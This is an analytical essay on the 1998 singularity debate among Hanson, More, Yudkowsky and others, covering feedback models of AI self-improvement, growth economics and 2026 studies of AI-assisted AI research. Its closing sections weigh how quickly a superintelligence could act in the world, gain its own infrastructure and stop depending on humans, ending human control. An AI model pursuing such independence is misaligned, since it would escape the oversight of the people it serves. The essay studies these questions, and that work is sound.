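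Hanson also thought that the history of AI showed the importance of many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another list member, asked what would happen if the rate of discovering small insights rose astronomically. He expected machines to evolve in a Lamarckian way, passing on improvements they had acquired, as human culture does but human bodies do not. Hanson agreed that this would make change faster if all else was equal, but replied that the questions at issue were how fast change would be and whether all else would be equal.

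### Human-level machines and very fast insects

Max More doubted the second premise, that once AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow "quickly and almost automatically". He noted that his doubts were the reverse of most people's. He was sure that human-level AI would come, and that faster hardware would then easily produce weak superhumanity, but he saw no reason why a human-level machine should be able to produce the strong kind. He pointed out that humans already had human-level intelligence, and their cognitive scientists had not raised it.

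He did not think speed would make up for this. A very fast human-like mind would still be limited in its imagination and its ability to follow long chains of reasoning, and it might find other pursuits as interesting as improving itself. Humans can already match a faster thinker by dividing a research problem among themselves. He thought millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but the difference would not be radical without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He allowed that each later step might be easier once superintelligence existed, and guessed that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

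Vinge did not really answer this, and instead described how software problems might prevent even human-level machines.

More's comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they have never been able to edit a brain, copy the result a thousand times and keep the version that works best. A machine of human ability could do this to its own program. Clark's remark about Lamarckian evolution points to the same difference. This would give the machine better opportunities to experiment but wouldn't supply the ideas, so More's demand for better ideas about intelligence is still partly justified.

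Chislenko made a similar objection about hardware. If programmers in 1998 could model a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, forty years of progress would give them a million times the memory and speed, but "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". (A million-fold increase in forty years is a doubling every two years.) Anything better would need new design methods, which slow humans would have to invent unless the designs could evolve automatically. He saw great promise in genetic algorithms, which breed programs by variation and selection. But he expected them to be limited by slow test cycles in fields such as spacecraft control, and by safety requirements in nuclear power stations or heart transplants.

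Hardware has since contributed more to AI progress than Chislenko expected. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the ability of AI models has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them, over many orders of magnitude. People had to invent the training methods, as Chislenko said they would, but once they had those methods, more computing power gave them better systems as well as faster ones.

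### Yudkowsky's doubling calculation

Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* made the most explicit argument for a runaway. Hanson quoted it to the list on 18 September as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In the essay, computer speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Eventually computers match human minds and take over the work. They spend two years doubling computer speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years of their own time but only one year on a human clock, and the one after that takes six months.

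The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. This is the engineer's case with *b* = 0, except that each step is a doubling instead of a 1% improvement. Yudkowsky called the projection pessimistic because it increased only the speed of thought, not its quality. In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) credited Good and Vinge with the idea of positive feedback but asked whether he had been the first, in early 1996, to suggest that the function might go to infinity.

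Hanson could not tell whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast hardware improves, so he tested two readings. On the first, the rate depends on humanity's total computing power, brains and machines together. But humanity had grown for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve, and the tripling of the world's population since 1930 had not produced a matching change in hardware doubling times. He also asked why the model left out the computation done by animals.

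On the second reading, only the thinking that goes into hardware research counts. Hanson believed that the rate of progress had not risen in proportion to the number of researchers over the previous half century, though he had no headcounts and asked whether anyone else did. He doubted that having many more people work on computers in 1700 would have greatly improved that era's very slow progress. He also did not expect that doubling the number of researchers the following year would halve the doubling time.

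Sullivan disputed Yudkowsky's premise that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced the existing rate of progress. Engineers already used programs to lay out chips and simulate them before building them, and each faster chip helped them design the next. Sullivan did not think people could have built the chips of 1998 without the earlier ones, at least not in two years. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computing with all its human thought, since most human thought goes into seeing, talking, handling office politics and tossing paper into wastebaskets.

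He divided the engineer's work into inventing possibilities, evaluating them and remembering the results. Paper had taken over much of the remembering, and computers were taking over the evaluation. He called the next step obvious but saw no reason why it should be explosive instead of exponential.

Sullivan was right that some feedback was already part of the steady curve. But as long as a person has to come up with the ideas, his speed limits the whole process, however quickly the computer checks them. The last step, in which a machine comes up with the ideas as well, would remove that limit. An explosion still might not follow, because some other part of the work could then become the slowest. Even so, decades of steady progress with people involved are a poor guide to what happens without them.

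Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that "Recursive Moore's Law" was implausible as a scenario, because nothing justified extending the doublings without end or giving the machines exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people. He said it also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He still thought it established a minimum. Once technology can improve the minds that produce it, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, and the record of unaided humans no longer applies. He wrote that anyone who works with positive feedback, from evolutionary biologists to marketers of competing standards, knows that it speeds things up vastly and carries them to extremes.

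The reply gives up the numbers but keeps the conclusion, which partly depended on them. Positive feedback operates at every value of *b* in the table, including those at which growth slows down, so the existence of a loop does not show that it is strong enough to run away. In August 2001 one of Yudkowsky's readers took the illustration as a forecast and calculated that the curve should go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky explained that it was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that the curve would begin only when there were human-equivalent AI researchers.

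### The figures Hanson asked for

Economists later produced a version of the figures that Hanson wanted. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) compared the steady progress of Moore's law with the research effort behind it. It estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, a figure cited in Harris's summary of Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis. The industry kept up the pace only by putting far more labour and capital into research. Hanson was therefore right that effort had risen by a large factor without shortening the doubling time.

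The same figures are less favourable to his conclusion. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each required roughly 14% more effort than the one before. A research staff of fixed size would have slowed steadily. But Yudkowsky's researchers run on the chips they design, so their effort doubles each time. Twice the effort on a task that is 14% harder takes about 57% as long, compared with 50% in his original calculation. The whole series of doublings then takes about 4.7 years instead of four.

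Hanson's doubt about doubling the number of researchers makes little difference here. Suppose that twice the effort raises the pace by only about 40%. The eighteen-fold increase in effort then raised useful work only about fourfold, so the difficulty of the task must have grown more slowly than it first appeared. The series still has a finite sum of about eight years.

These calculations assume that faster thought can replace everything the industry spent its research money on. That seems very unlikely, since the money also paid for laboratories and equipment, and a designer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a test chip. The history of chips is therefore weak evidence against a runaway if hardening is the only obstacle, but much better evidence if research needs several things besides thinking.

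### Thorstad's critique and the replies

Thorstad gives both reasons, among others, for doubting that machine intelligence will grow explosively. Good ideas become harder to find, and progress in AI needs improvements in many components, any of which might delay the rest. He adds that money, energy and physics will limit growth, and that large improvements in hardware have often produced modest improvements in results. Nobody thinks that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, though the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by about that factor, from 3,500 to 114 billion.

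Chess is a standard example of the last point. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. They rise in a remarkably straight line despite exponential growth in computing power. But the ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the improvement counts as modest depends on the unit, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence. For the feedback argument, it is more useful to ask how much a better system speeds up research.

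Thorstad also examines the arguments in favor. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which is roughly the claim that *b* never rises above 1. One of his examples was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over the average person in designing systems led to the computer. Thorstad replies that such an example shows only that the relationship holds at one point, but an explosion requires it to hold throughout. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the first computer. Bostrom claimed in *Superintelligence* that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of systems every eighteen months, but the semiconductor figures show that the effort was far from constant.

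A commenter on Harris's summary objected that Thorstad's reasons do not rule out a runaway. He cited Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who showed in 2023 that growth can become hyperbolic (reaching infinity in finite time) even when ideas get much harder to find. This happens if AI can replace people at most useful tasks and the extra output pays for more AI workers, because the number of researchers then grows along with what they produce. Another commenter thought the bottleneck argument proved too much, because AI had become superhuman at games such as chess and Go despite such bottlenecks.

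A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns decisive. Thorstad offers them as one reason for doubt and then looks for an argument strong enough to overcome it. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims, as Good did, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is a weaker reason to be confident that no explosion will happen, because the strength of the loop is an empirical question and Thorstad does not measure it.

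### AI research since 2025

Yudkowsky told Hanson during the symposium that the dispute would come down to either the dynamics of a specific AI or a battle of analogies that nobody could resolve. In 1998 there was no suitable AI to examine. Since 2025, companies have used AI systems for a growing share of the work of building the next systems, which people now call recursive self-improvement.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its staff's coding has changed. They wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much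 code.

Spending at OpenAI has risen even more steeply. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He guessed that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code and spending are both inputs to research. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, and agents may write more code than a person would for the same purpose. The companies are also reporting on themselves, and they sell the products whose usefulness they report.

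Cunningham and his eight co-authors examine whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms. They call the result a "self-sustaining acceleration" if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and computer chips. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1% change in an input. If the total elasticity of new algorithmic progress to the existing level of algorithms is below one, growth fizzles out. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and above one it accelerates. These cases match the three futures of Hanson's engineer, with *b* above, at and below 1 respectively.

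For their estimate, they rearrange this condition so that acceleration requires the product of three quantities to exceed one:

- The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. They put it at 1, because both have been roughly tripling every year.
- The second is how much a more capable AI adds to research effort. They call this the hardest to measure.
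- The third is how much better algorithms raise capability. They put it at about 6.5, on a scale in which each unit is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models.

The threshold for the second quantity is 1 divided by 6.5, so each extra point of capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.6. At that level, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration fades unless the supply of people, chips or other inputs keeps growing.

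The estimate depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Reported speed-ups are 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers and about four times in Anthropic's documentation for one of its models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budget goes on running AI researchers. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5 times a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to ten times a year for the whole process. If the tenfold figure replaces the tripling in the formula, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the calculated 9%. If research effort has lately grown faster than assumed, the threshold rises again. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold over six months.

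Two people at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, helped write the paper, and they describe the calculation in METR (2026) as "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to growth faster than exponential or to research without humans. Hanson had run into the same problem with "singularity".

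The 2026 paper also makes Hanson's point about easy improvements more exact. If training an AI involves two necessary processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost falls quickly at first, then hardly at all, because the cost of the other process remains. Growth of this kind comes in spurts. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code already running at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Current systems do seem uneven in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given eight to forty hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do badly at complex debugging.

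*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates speed from feedback, much as the engineer's *T* and *b* do. In its basic model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself. Whether it does depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove there is a runaway, and a runaway could begin before anyone saw progress accelerate. It could also end as the remaining problems got harder. When the model includes several organisations that share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is, so a company that measured only its own feedback might miss it.

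## Would faster thinking raise the economy's growth rate?

AI research is a small part of what people do, so a machine that improved itself quickly would not necessarily make the whole economy grow quickly. In his formal comment, Hanson considered whether Vinge's accelerating progress could mean accelerating economic growth. He wrote that the large literature on growth offers little support for any simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or clock speed. A thinker that is smarter or runs on a faster clock finishes calculations sooner, which makes some kinds of production cheaper. World output then jumps once, but Hanson saw no reason to expect it to grow faster afterwards.

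### A jump in output, or faster growth

Economists call a one-time rise in output a level effect. A growth effect is a lasting rise in output's growth rate. To see the difference, suppose an economy grows by 3.4% a year, Hanson's figure for the world in 1995, and so doubles about every twenty years. Suppose also that thinking accounts for 10% of all costs, and that an invention makes it a thousand times faster.

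The size of the jump depends on how easily producers can substitute extra thinking for other inputs. In the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, each input is raised to the power of its share of costs, so output rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power 0.1, which is almost exactly 2. If producers must instead combine inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame, output rises much less. Thinking becomes practically free, but the other 90% of costs remain, so the same resources produce only about 11% more. The jump equals about twenty years of ordinary growth in the first case and about three in the second, and in both cases the economy then continues to grow at 3.4% a year.

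People living through the change might not be able to tell which kind of effect they were seeing. If businesses took ten years to adopt the invention and output doubled as a result, the economy would grow by nearly 11% a year for the decade before slowing again.

Hanson's objection also assumes that the improvement happens only once, whereas Vinge expected machines to keep getting faster. If the speed of thinking doubled every two years and thinking kept its 10% share of costs, the Cobb-Douglas economy would grow about 3.5 percentage points faster for as long as the doublings continued. Repeated level effects would then produce a growth effect, though growth would be steady rather than explosive. If inputs had to be used in fixed proportions, no number of doublings could add more than about 11% to output. Hanson's conclusion is much safer if other inputs are hard to replace with thought.

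He considered one way a single jump could have lasting consequences. There is some reason to suspect that growth speeds up as the world economy gets larger, and improving intelligence makes it larger. But he pointed out that this process would have been going on for millennia, so it gives no reason to expect anything faster than the historical trend.

Hanson is right that an invention that doubled output would only move the economy forward along the same growth curve. But if the growth rate is exactly proportional to output, that curve is already explosive. With growth now at 3.4%, output would reach infinity in about 29 years without any new invention. The invention would also double the growth rate, cutting the wait to about 15 years.

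### Brains, computers and world output

By 7 September Hanson thought the central issue was timing. He expected most thoughtful people to accept that if humanity's descendants had another billion years to improve their technology, superhuman machines might eventually appear and the world might become very hard to imagine. Vinge thought much of this was likely to happen within a few years. When More had also challenged him on speed, Vinge had simply referred him to his reply to Bostrom, which compared natural selection with human thought.

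In his two historical objections to Vinge, one about brains and the other about computers, Hanson measured progress by growth in world product, though he was not certain this measure was valid.

By that measure, the failure of faster computers to raise growth much is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small input can improve quickly without noticeably changing the total. If computing made up 1% of costs and its speed doubled every two years, a Cobb-Douglas economy would grow only about a third of a percentage point faster. That would be easy to miss among wars, recessions and changes in population. Finney similarly suggested that the world still had too little computer power for it to matter much.

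Finney expected this to change because cheaper hardware and a larger economy would take the world's computing power past that of all human brains within a few decades. Hanson, in a message that appears with those of Finney and colleagues, inferred from this a doubling time of about two years, which he thought might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

That growth rate would still be extraordinary for an economy, since output would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, which would take about two centuries at 3.4%. Hanson's figure also favors Finney's position, because output keeps pace with computing only if thought accounts for nearly all of production. But the figure may be too low in another respect. If a thousand times more computing produced a thousand times more discoveries each year, the growth rate itself might keep rising, unless the remaining discoveries became proportionally harder.

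### Hanson's model of investment

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) worked out what a technology would have to do to make the world economy grow explosively. He defined capital broadly as anything that helps make what people want, including a musician's skill as well as a factory. People can use capital to make products or more capital. Technology determines which investment projects are possible and how well they pay, while human nature determines how much people are willing to invest at a given rate of return.

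The model has two modes. In the slow mode, human impatience sets the rate of return. People want some reward for waiting, but a slightly higher return leads them to save much more, so better technology mainly increases saving and barely raises returns. In the fast mode, people already invest nearly as much as they can. The world's wealth then limits investment, so better projects can raise returns and growth substantially.

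Hanson expressed this in four equations:

- *r* = *p* + *ag* gives the supply of capital. Here *r* is the market rate of return, *p* is the rate at which people discount the future, *g* is the growth of consumption per person, and *a* measures aversion to risk. People who expect to be richer tomorrow want a higher return for giving something up today.
- *A* = *A*(*s*) gives the demand. If investors devote a fraction *s* of capital to making more capital, *A* is the total return on the worst project they fund.
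- *r* = *iA* allows for benefits that go to other people, such as competitors who copy an invention. The investor keeps only the fraction *i*, which Hanson called internality.
- *g* + *n* = *sA* gives total growth, where *n* is the growth rate of population.

He took *p* to be about 3% a year and *a* to be about 1, and defended both on evolutionary grounds. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources for a child one generation from now half as much as resources for themselves today. A discount rate of 3% halves the value of something in 23 years, or about a generation.

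Combining the equations gives *A*(*s*) = (*p* − *an*)/(*i* − *as*), and hence:

*g* + *n* = *s*(*p* − *an*)/(*i* − *as*)

(Hanson's paper has a version of this formula with only *g* on the left, but his historical figures fit total growth.) As *s* approaches *i*/*a*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and growth rises sharply. When *a* is 1, the limit on saving is *i*. Hanson set *i* at 50%, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. The first row below is his estimate for 1995, and the others follow from the formula if population keeps growing by 1.4% a year.

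| Saving as a share of its limit (*s*/*i*) | Total growth per year | Market return | Total return on the worst funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 3.4% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 8% | 16% |
| 90% | 14.4% | 16% | 32% |
| 95% | 30.4% | 32% | 64% |
| 99% | 158% | 160% | 320% |

The conditions in the last column are demanding. For the economy to grow by 30% a year, even the least attractive funded project must return 64%. Investment must also benefit outsiders on balance, because *i* must be less than 1 for saving to reach its limit.

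A few spectacular projects would not raise the growth rate much, because investors race to be first. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it many very profitable opportunities, but companies had earlier competed harder for that position because they expected those profits. In general, someone starts a project as soon as they expect an ordinary return, so the larger return from waiting is lost. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much more productive may therefore not affect growth at all. To raise growth substantially, it has to improve the worst projects that get funded, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

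Bottlenecks make this harder. Hanson noted that even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the short-term effect on the economy would be minor, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. He doubted that any single technology could quickly push the world into the fast mode, though many technologies together might do so over decades. He wrote that anyone who disagreed should explain in standard economic terms why their favoured technology would meet the conditions.

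Hanson's date for the fast mode is much less convincing than his conditions for it. He estimated that saving had risen from 34% of its limit in 1825 to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995, and extended the line to nearly 100% around 2150. In a published commentary on the paper, Bostrom objected that this rested on three data points and a very crude fourth for 1750. He also suggested that people might have saved more because plague, upheaval and grasping monarchs threatened their savings less. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was problematic. He said he had offered it mainly to show where the economy had been, and did not expect better data to keep following a straight line.

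Another weakness in the date is that Hanson calculated these saving rates from growth rates, using the model itself, rather than observing them. If population growth slowed from 1.4% to 1% and nothing else changed, the 68% would fall to 60%, undoing about forty years of the supposed trend.

Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology together would have a wide enough range of uses to bring about a singularity. But he warned that the social effects might invalidate the model, for example if nobody could enforce property rights or there were no longer many competing agents. Hanson replied that a loss of property rights might change the parameters dramatically without invalidating the model. He was fairly confident that many competitors would remain, because he doubted that early breakthroughs in either field would lead to advanced ones so quickly.

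Another commentator, Billy Brown, argued in 1999 that economic growth was a poor measure of human benefit. Computers had improved enormously, he wrote, with only modest effects on the economy. Molecular manufacturing might do the same for cars and other goods, so that a car cost a few pennies while official output grew only slowly. Hanson answered that a rapid fall in the price of most material goods would certainly show up as rapid growth, and Brown later conceded that his complaint was about the accuracy of government statistics. That accuracy still matters for the test that used computers. Hanson acknowledged that published statistics leave out many kinds of benefit, so some of the growth he could not find may have gone unmeasured.

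### When workers can be manufactured

The model also assumes that population grows by less than about 3% a year. Human biology makes that a safe assumption, but it would fail if people could manufacture workers. In his formal comment, Hanson accepted that uploads might cause spurts of growth, partly by removing the biological limits on how fast "human" capital can reproduce.

He took the idea further on 27 September, a week after the official discussion of Vinge's concept had ended. His best attempt at a theory was that economic growth was limited by how fast the working population could grow. Uploads or AIs would remove that limit. Growth would then be limited by how fast workers could become more productive, which might be the rate at which computer hardware improved. He thought the argument might be worth formalising within the usual growth models.

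Suppose that, in a textbook model, labour earns two-thirds of all income, capital earns the rest, and an invention doubles the productivity of both. Output rises, so people save more and build more machines. But the number of workers has not changed, so each new machine adds less than the one before, until growth returns to its old rate. The invention has a level effect, meaning that output ends up about 2.8 times higher than it would have been but grows no faster than before.

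Now suppose that investors can buy workers as well as machines. Returns to investment no longer fall, because each new machine can have a new worker to run it. If capital worth 100 produces 30 a year, and its owners reinvest half of that and lose 5 to wear, the economy grows by 10% a year. If productivity doubles, the same capital produces 60. The owners reinvest 30 and still lose 5, so growth rises to 25% and stays there. The same invention now has a growth effect because the economy can produce more labor, the input that used to be scarce.

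In practice, people might remain necessary for some tasks. The next table assumes a Cobb-Douglas economy in which investment can expand every other input.

| Share of costs that pays for human work | Long-run growth per person if productivity rises 1% a year | Eventual effect of a one-time doubling of productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.5% | Output 2.8 times higher |
| One-third | 3% | Output 8 times higher |
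| 10% | 10% | Output about 1,000 times higher |
| None | Growth keeps accelerating | Growth permanently faster |

When the human share is 10%, a single doubling of productivity is still technically a level effect, but it eventually raises output a thousandfold, over a century or more of unusually fast growth. The distinction between level and growth effects, though sharp in theory, becomes less useful as the human share shrinks. The result again depends heavily on how easily machines can substitute for people. If producers need a fixed amount of human work for each unit of output, growth will depend on the number of people and their productivity at those tasks, however many machines there are.

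A machine worker of ordinary ability is enough for this argument, provided that it is cheap to make and can do most kinds of work. It does not have to think faster than people. Hanson's original objection to faster thinking therefore still stands, but the economic case for rapid growth does not depend on the claim he disputed.

Vinge did not make this case himself. The surviving version of his reply to Hanson's comment discusses whether people could understand superhuman minds, including the comparison with a goldfish, but not the argument about growth. Hanson ended up making the best economic argument for a conclusion close to the one he had criticised.

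Hanson also had a historical argument. Finney reminded the list that Hanson had fitted curves to the history of the world economy and found that its doubling time had fallen in a few fairly distinct steps. Continuing the pattern suggested that the doubling time would fall to two years within the next few decades, possibly followed by an even more dramatic change a few years later. Hanson called this the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, but said that a lot of uncertainty remained without a theory of what would cause the change. The first version of his paper on the subject is dated 11 September 1998, in the first week of the symposium. Announcing a revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) wrote that the paper basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century.

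### The 2008 essay and later economics

In June 2008, Hanson combined the historical pattern with the argument about labour in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum. He estimated that the hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. After the Industrial Revolution, world output approached a doubling time of about 15 years, 60 times faster again. He called each of these transitions a singularity.

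If another transition brought a similar increase, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson wrote that the economy would then double in between a week and a month, but his factors imply about three weeks to three months. He also noted that output had doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so by this count the next transition was already overdue.

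Two transitions are very little evidence for a pattern, and Hanson warned against confidently expecting it to continue. The figures he used for 1950 to 2003 also showed fairly steady growth, with little sign of recent acceleration. That counts against the idea that the growth rate rises smoothly as the economy gets larger. It is compatible with long eras of steady growth separated by sudden changes, but such a pattern gives little warning of the next change.

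The theory in the essay is more useful than the pattern. Hanson argued that no improvement in a small sector alone could transform growth. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of American output, so even radical nanotechnology would have a limited effect. Wages, however, accounted for about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Almost every project uses labour, including the worst one that anyone funds, and this helps to meet the strict condition in his 1998 model.

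He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of particular brains, because he thought copying a brain would be easier than understanding the mind. The first machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. He gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate:

1. Manufacturers could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. This alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates.
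2. The cost of computing had long been falling much faster than the economy was growing, so the cost of workers would start to fall at that rate too.
3. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, which should make computers themselves improve faster.

One objection is that machines have been taking over human tasks for centuries without causing explosive growth. Hanson answered by picturing tasks as a landscape, with the sea covering those that machines do best. As machines improve, the sea rises and floods some human tasks, but the remaining ones become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and raised the wages of machinists and designers. Growth would respond very differently if the sea reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would cover a vast number of jobs at once. He expected brain emulations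 to produce such a plateau because their relative abilities would be close to people's.

This explains why past automation might be a poor guide, but bottlenecks remain a problem. If wages are two-thirds of costs, other inputs cannot expand, and inputs must be used in fixed proportions, free labour can at most triple output. Hanson argued that much of the remaining third also represents earlier labour, such as the work of entrepreneurs, which machines could presumably also do. His argument does not apply to land and applies only partly to energy and raw materials.

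Vinge, who also wrote for that issue of the magazine, admired the essay. On his blog, Hanson quoted Vinge as writing that it "produces spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness", although some weirdness leaked into the later part. Hanson added that the published opening was bolder than his last draft, which had said only that such a discontinuity "may" come. One of his readers questioned the choice of precedents, suggesting that if Vinge was right about the end of the human era, the closest precedent was the evolution of humans, when exchanging thoughts in words replaced exchanging DNA as the way of finding improvements. Farming and industry made humans more productive but left them in charge, so their growth rates may reveal little about an event that would end human control.

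Later economic models have kept the condition Hanson identified. The hyperbolic growth that Erdil and Besiroglu described in 2023 also depends on AI workers that can replace people at most useful tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the feedback in AI research was too weak to sustain an acceleration. Their estimate is not a forecast for the world economy, whose growth also depends on how far machines replace workers. If other industries needed human labour in fixed proportions, AI research could accelerate without limit and still raise only the level of their output, not its long-run growth rate. Cheap machine workers could also make the economy grow much faster even if the feedback in research died out.

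## What would slow a superintelligence acting in the world

More's second objection to Vinge concerned the first days and weeks after a superintelligence appeared, whereas Hanson's argument about growth concerned the long run. More granted that a mind far beyond the human level might appear suddenly within a few decades. But he doubted that everything would then change within a few weeks, or that the old rules would cease to apply.

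### Money, partners and experiments

Max More thought the idea of an overnight transformation came more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. To change anything physical, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, all of which act at their own pace. More conceded that advances in pure reasoning might come with less delay, but he expected the "speed and viscosity" of the rest of the world to limit physical and organisational change. As the superintelligence became part of the economy, it would slightly speed up everything around it but mostly work at the pace of slower organisations.

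Max More thought the pace of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. He expected one or a few to make little difference. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but didn't think he could change the world single-handedly. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, in which case it could spread quickly and speed up change. Even then, he expected institutions to slow change enough to produce only a "Surge".

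A Surge would rule out the very fast transition Vinge expected, but it is consistent with his two points. Max More judged the singularity by how steeply progress would rise, which Vinge regarded as a side effect. Even if superhuman minds took thirty years to transform the world, their work could be harder to understand than any earlier progress.

More also said that very fast human-like minds would have to conduct experiments and wait for the results. Suppose that developing a new material takes thirty months, in ten rounds of one month of thinking and two months in the laboratory. A weakly superhuman mind that thinks instantly, but no better than a person, still needs ten rounds and finishes in twenty months. A strongly superhuman mind that also chooses its experiments well enough to need only three rounds finishes in six. Waiting for results is therefore a much better objection to weak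 superhumanity than to strong superhumanity, though More had no way to estimate how many experiments a far better mind would need.

He cited computers as historical evidence. Businesses had used them for decades, he wrote, but apparent productivity gains had come only in the last few years, as companies redesigned their processes around them. The economist Robert Solow had pointed out the mismatch between investment in computers and productivity figures in 1987 (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026).

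The delay has several possible causes besides the one More gave. Computers were a small part of the economy, and official statistics may have missed some of their benefits. Computers also improved enormously, so part of the wait was for machines good enough to justify reorganising a company. More was probably right that the reorganisation itself also took time, but people had to do it. A superintelligence, unlike those computers, could presumably plan the reorganisation too.

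### Benford's resistive term

Benford made a related objection in terms of physics. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there are always such terms. For example, if someone pushes a child's swing in time with its natural motion, each push adds to the last. In the simplest equations, the size of its motion settles at *F*/(*cω*), where *F* is the strength of the push, *ω* its frequency and *c* the resistance, so it is infinite only if *c* is zero.

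The formula also limits the objection, since a small resistance still allows an enormous, though finite, swing. Vinge did not claim that anything would become infinite, so he only needed the resistance to be small.

Benford expected resistance because nothing works perfectly. If a small part of humanity tried to separate itself from the rest, glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt it. He thought most people would take no part and would barely notice, but those who went ahead would still need necessities, and protection from an outraged and envious humanity. To command physical power, they would have to deal with everyone else. It is odd to expect people to be outraged by something they barely notice, but the group would depend on others even without outrage, since a power company could cut off its electricity for other reasons.

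Vinge replied that there might be problems nobody had guessed, and that some barriers that seemed immovable might be misconceptions. He disagreed outright only about the new minds' dependence on humans. He thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need the people who had stayed behind.

Yudkowsky's biblical parody, which appears among the posts by Finney and colleagues, makes fun of the worry that a lack of infrastructure will bring down the superintelligent. In the parody, the science fiction authors expect this because they have watched the government mismanage the space programme. The joke may explain why a novelist would have this worry, but it doesn't show that the worry is wrong. A new mind would begin on computers that people had built and depend on electricity that people supplied. Vinge's "soon" covers the whole period in which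 More's and Benford's objections apply, and he didn't estimate how long that period would last.

Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for this part of his case. He told the list on 18 September that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology, but that Drexler assured him that "fast infrastructures" existed. Two days earlier, Hanson had written that Drexler privately held dramatic opinions about how soon nanotechnology would come and how fast the world would then change, but had never, as far as Hanson knew, defended them in public. Yudkowsky's claim that a fast mind could quickly change the world was therefore much less well argued than his confidence suggested.

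### Superintelligence with and without nanotechnology

Bostrom considered the physical means separately from the intelligence. He thought superintelligence and nanotechnology were the two most important future technologies, and that either might come first. By nanotechnology he meant a mature form that includes a nearly general assembler, a machine able to build almost anything from molecules. There are then four possible worlds:

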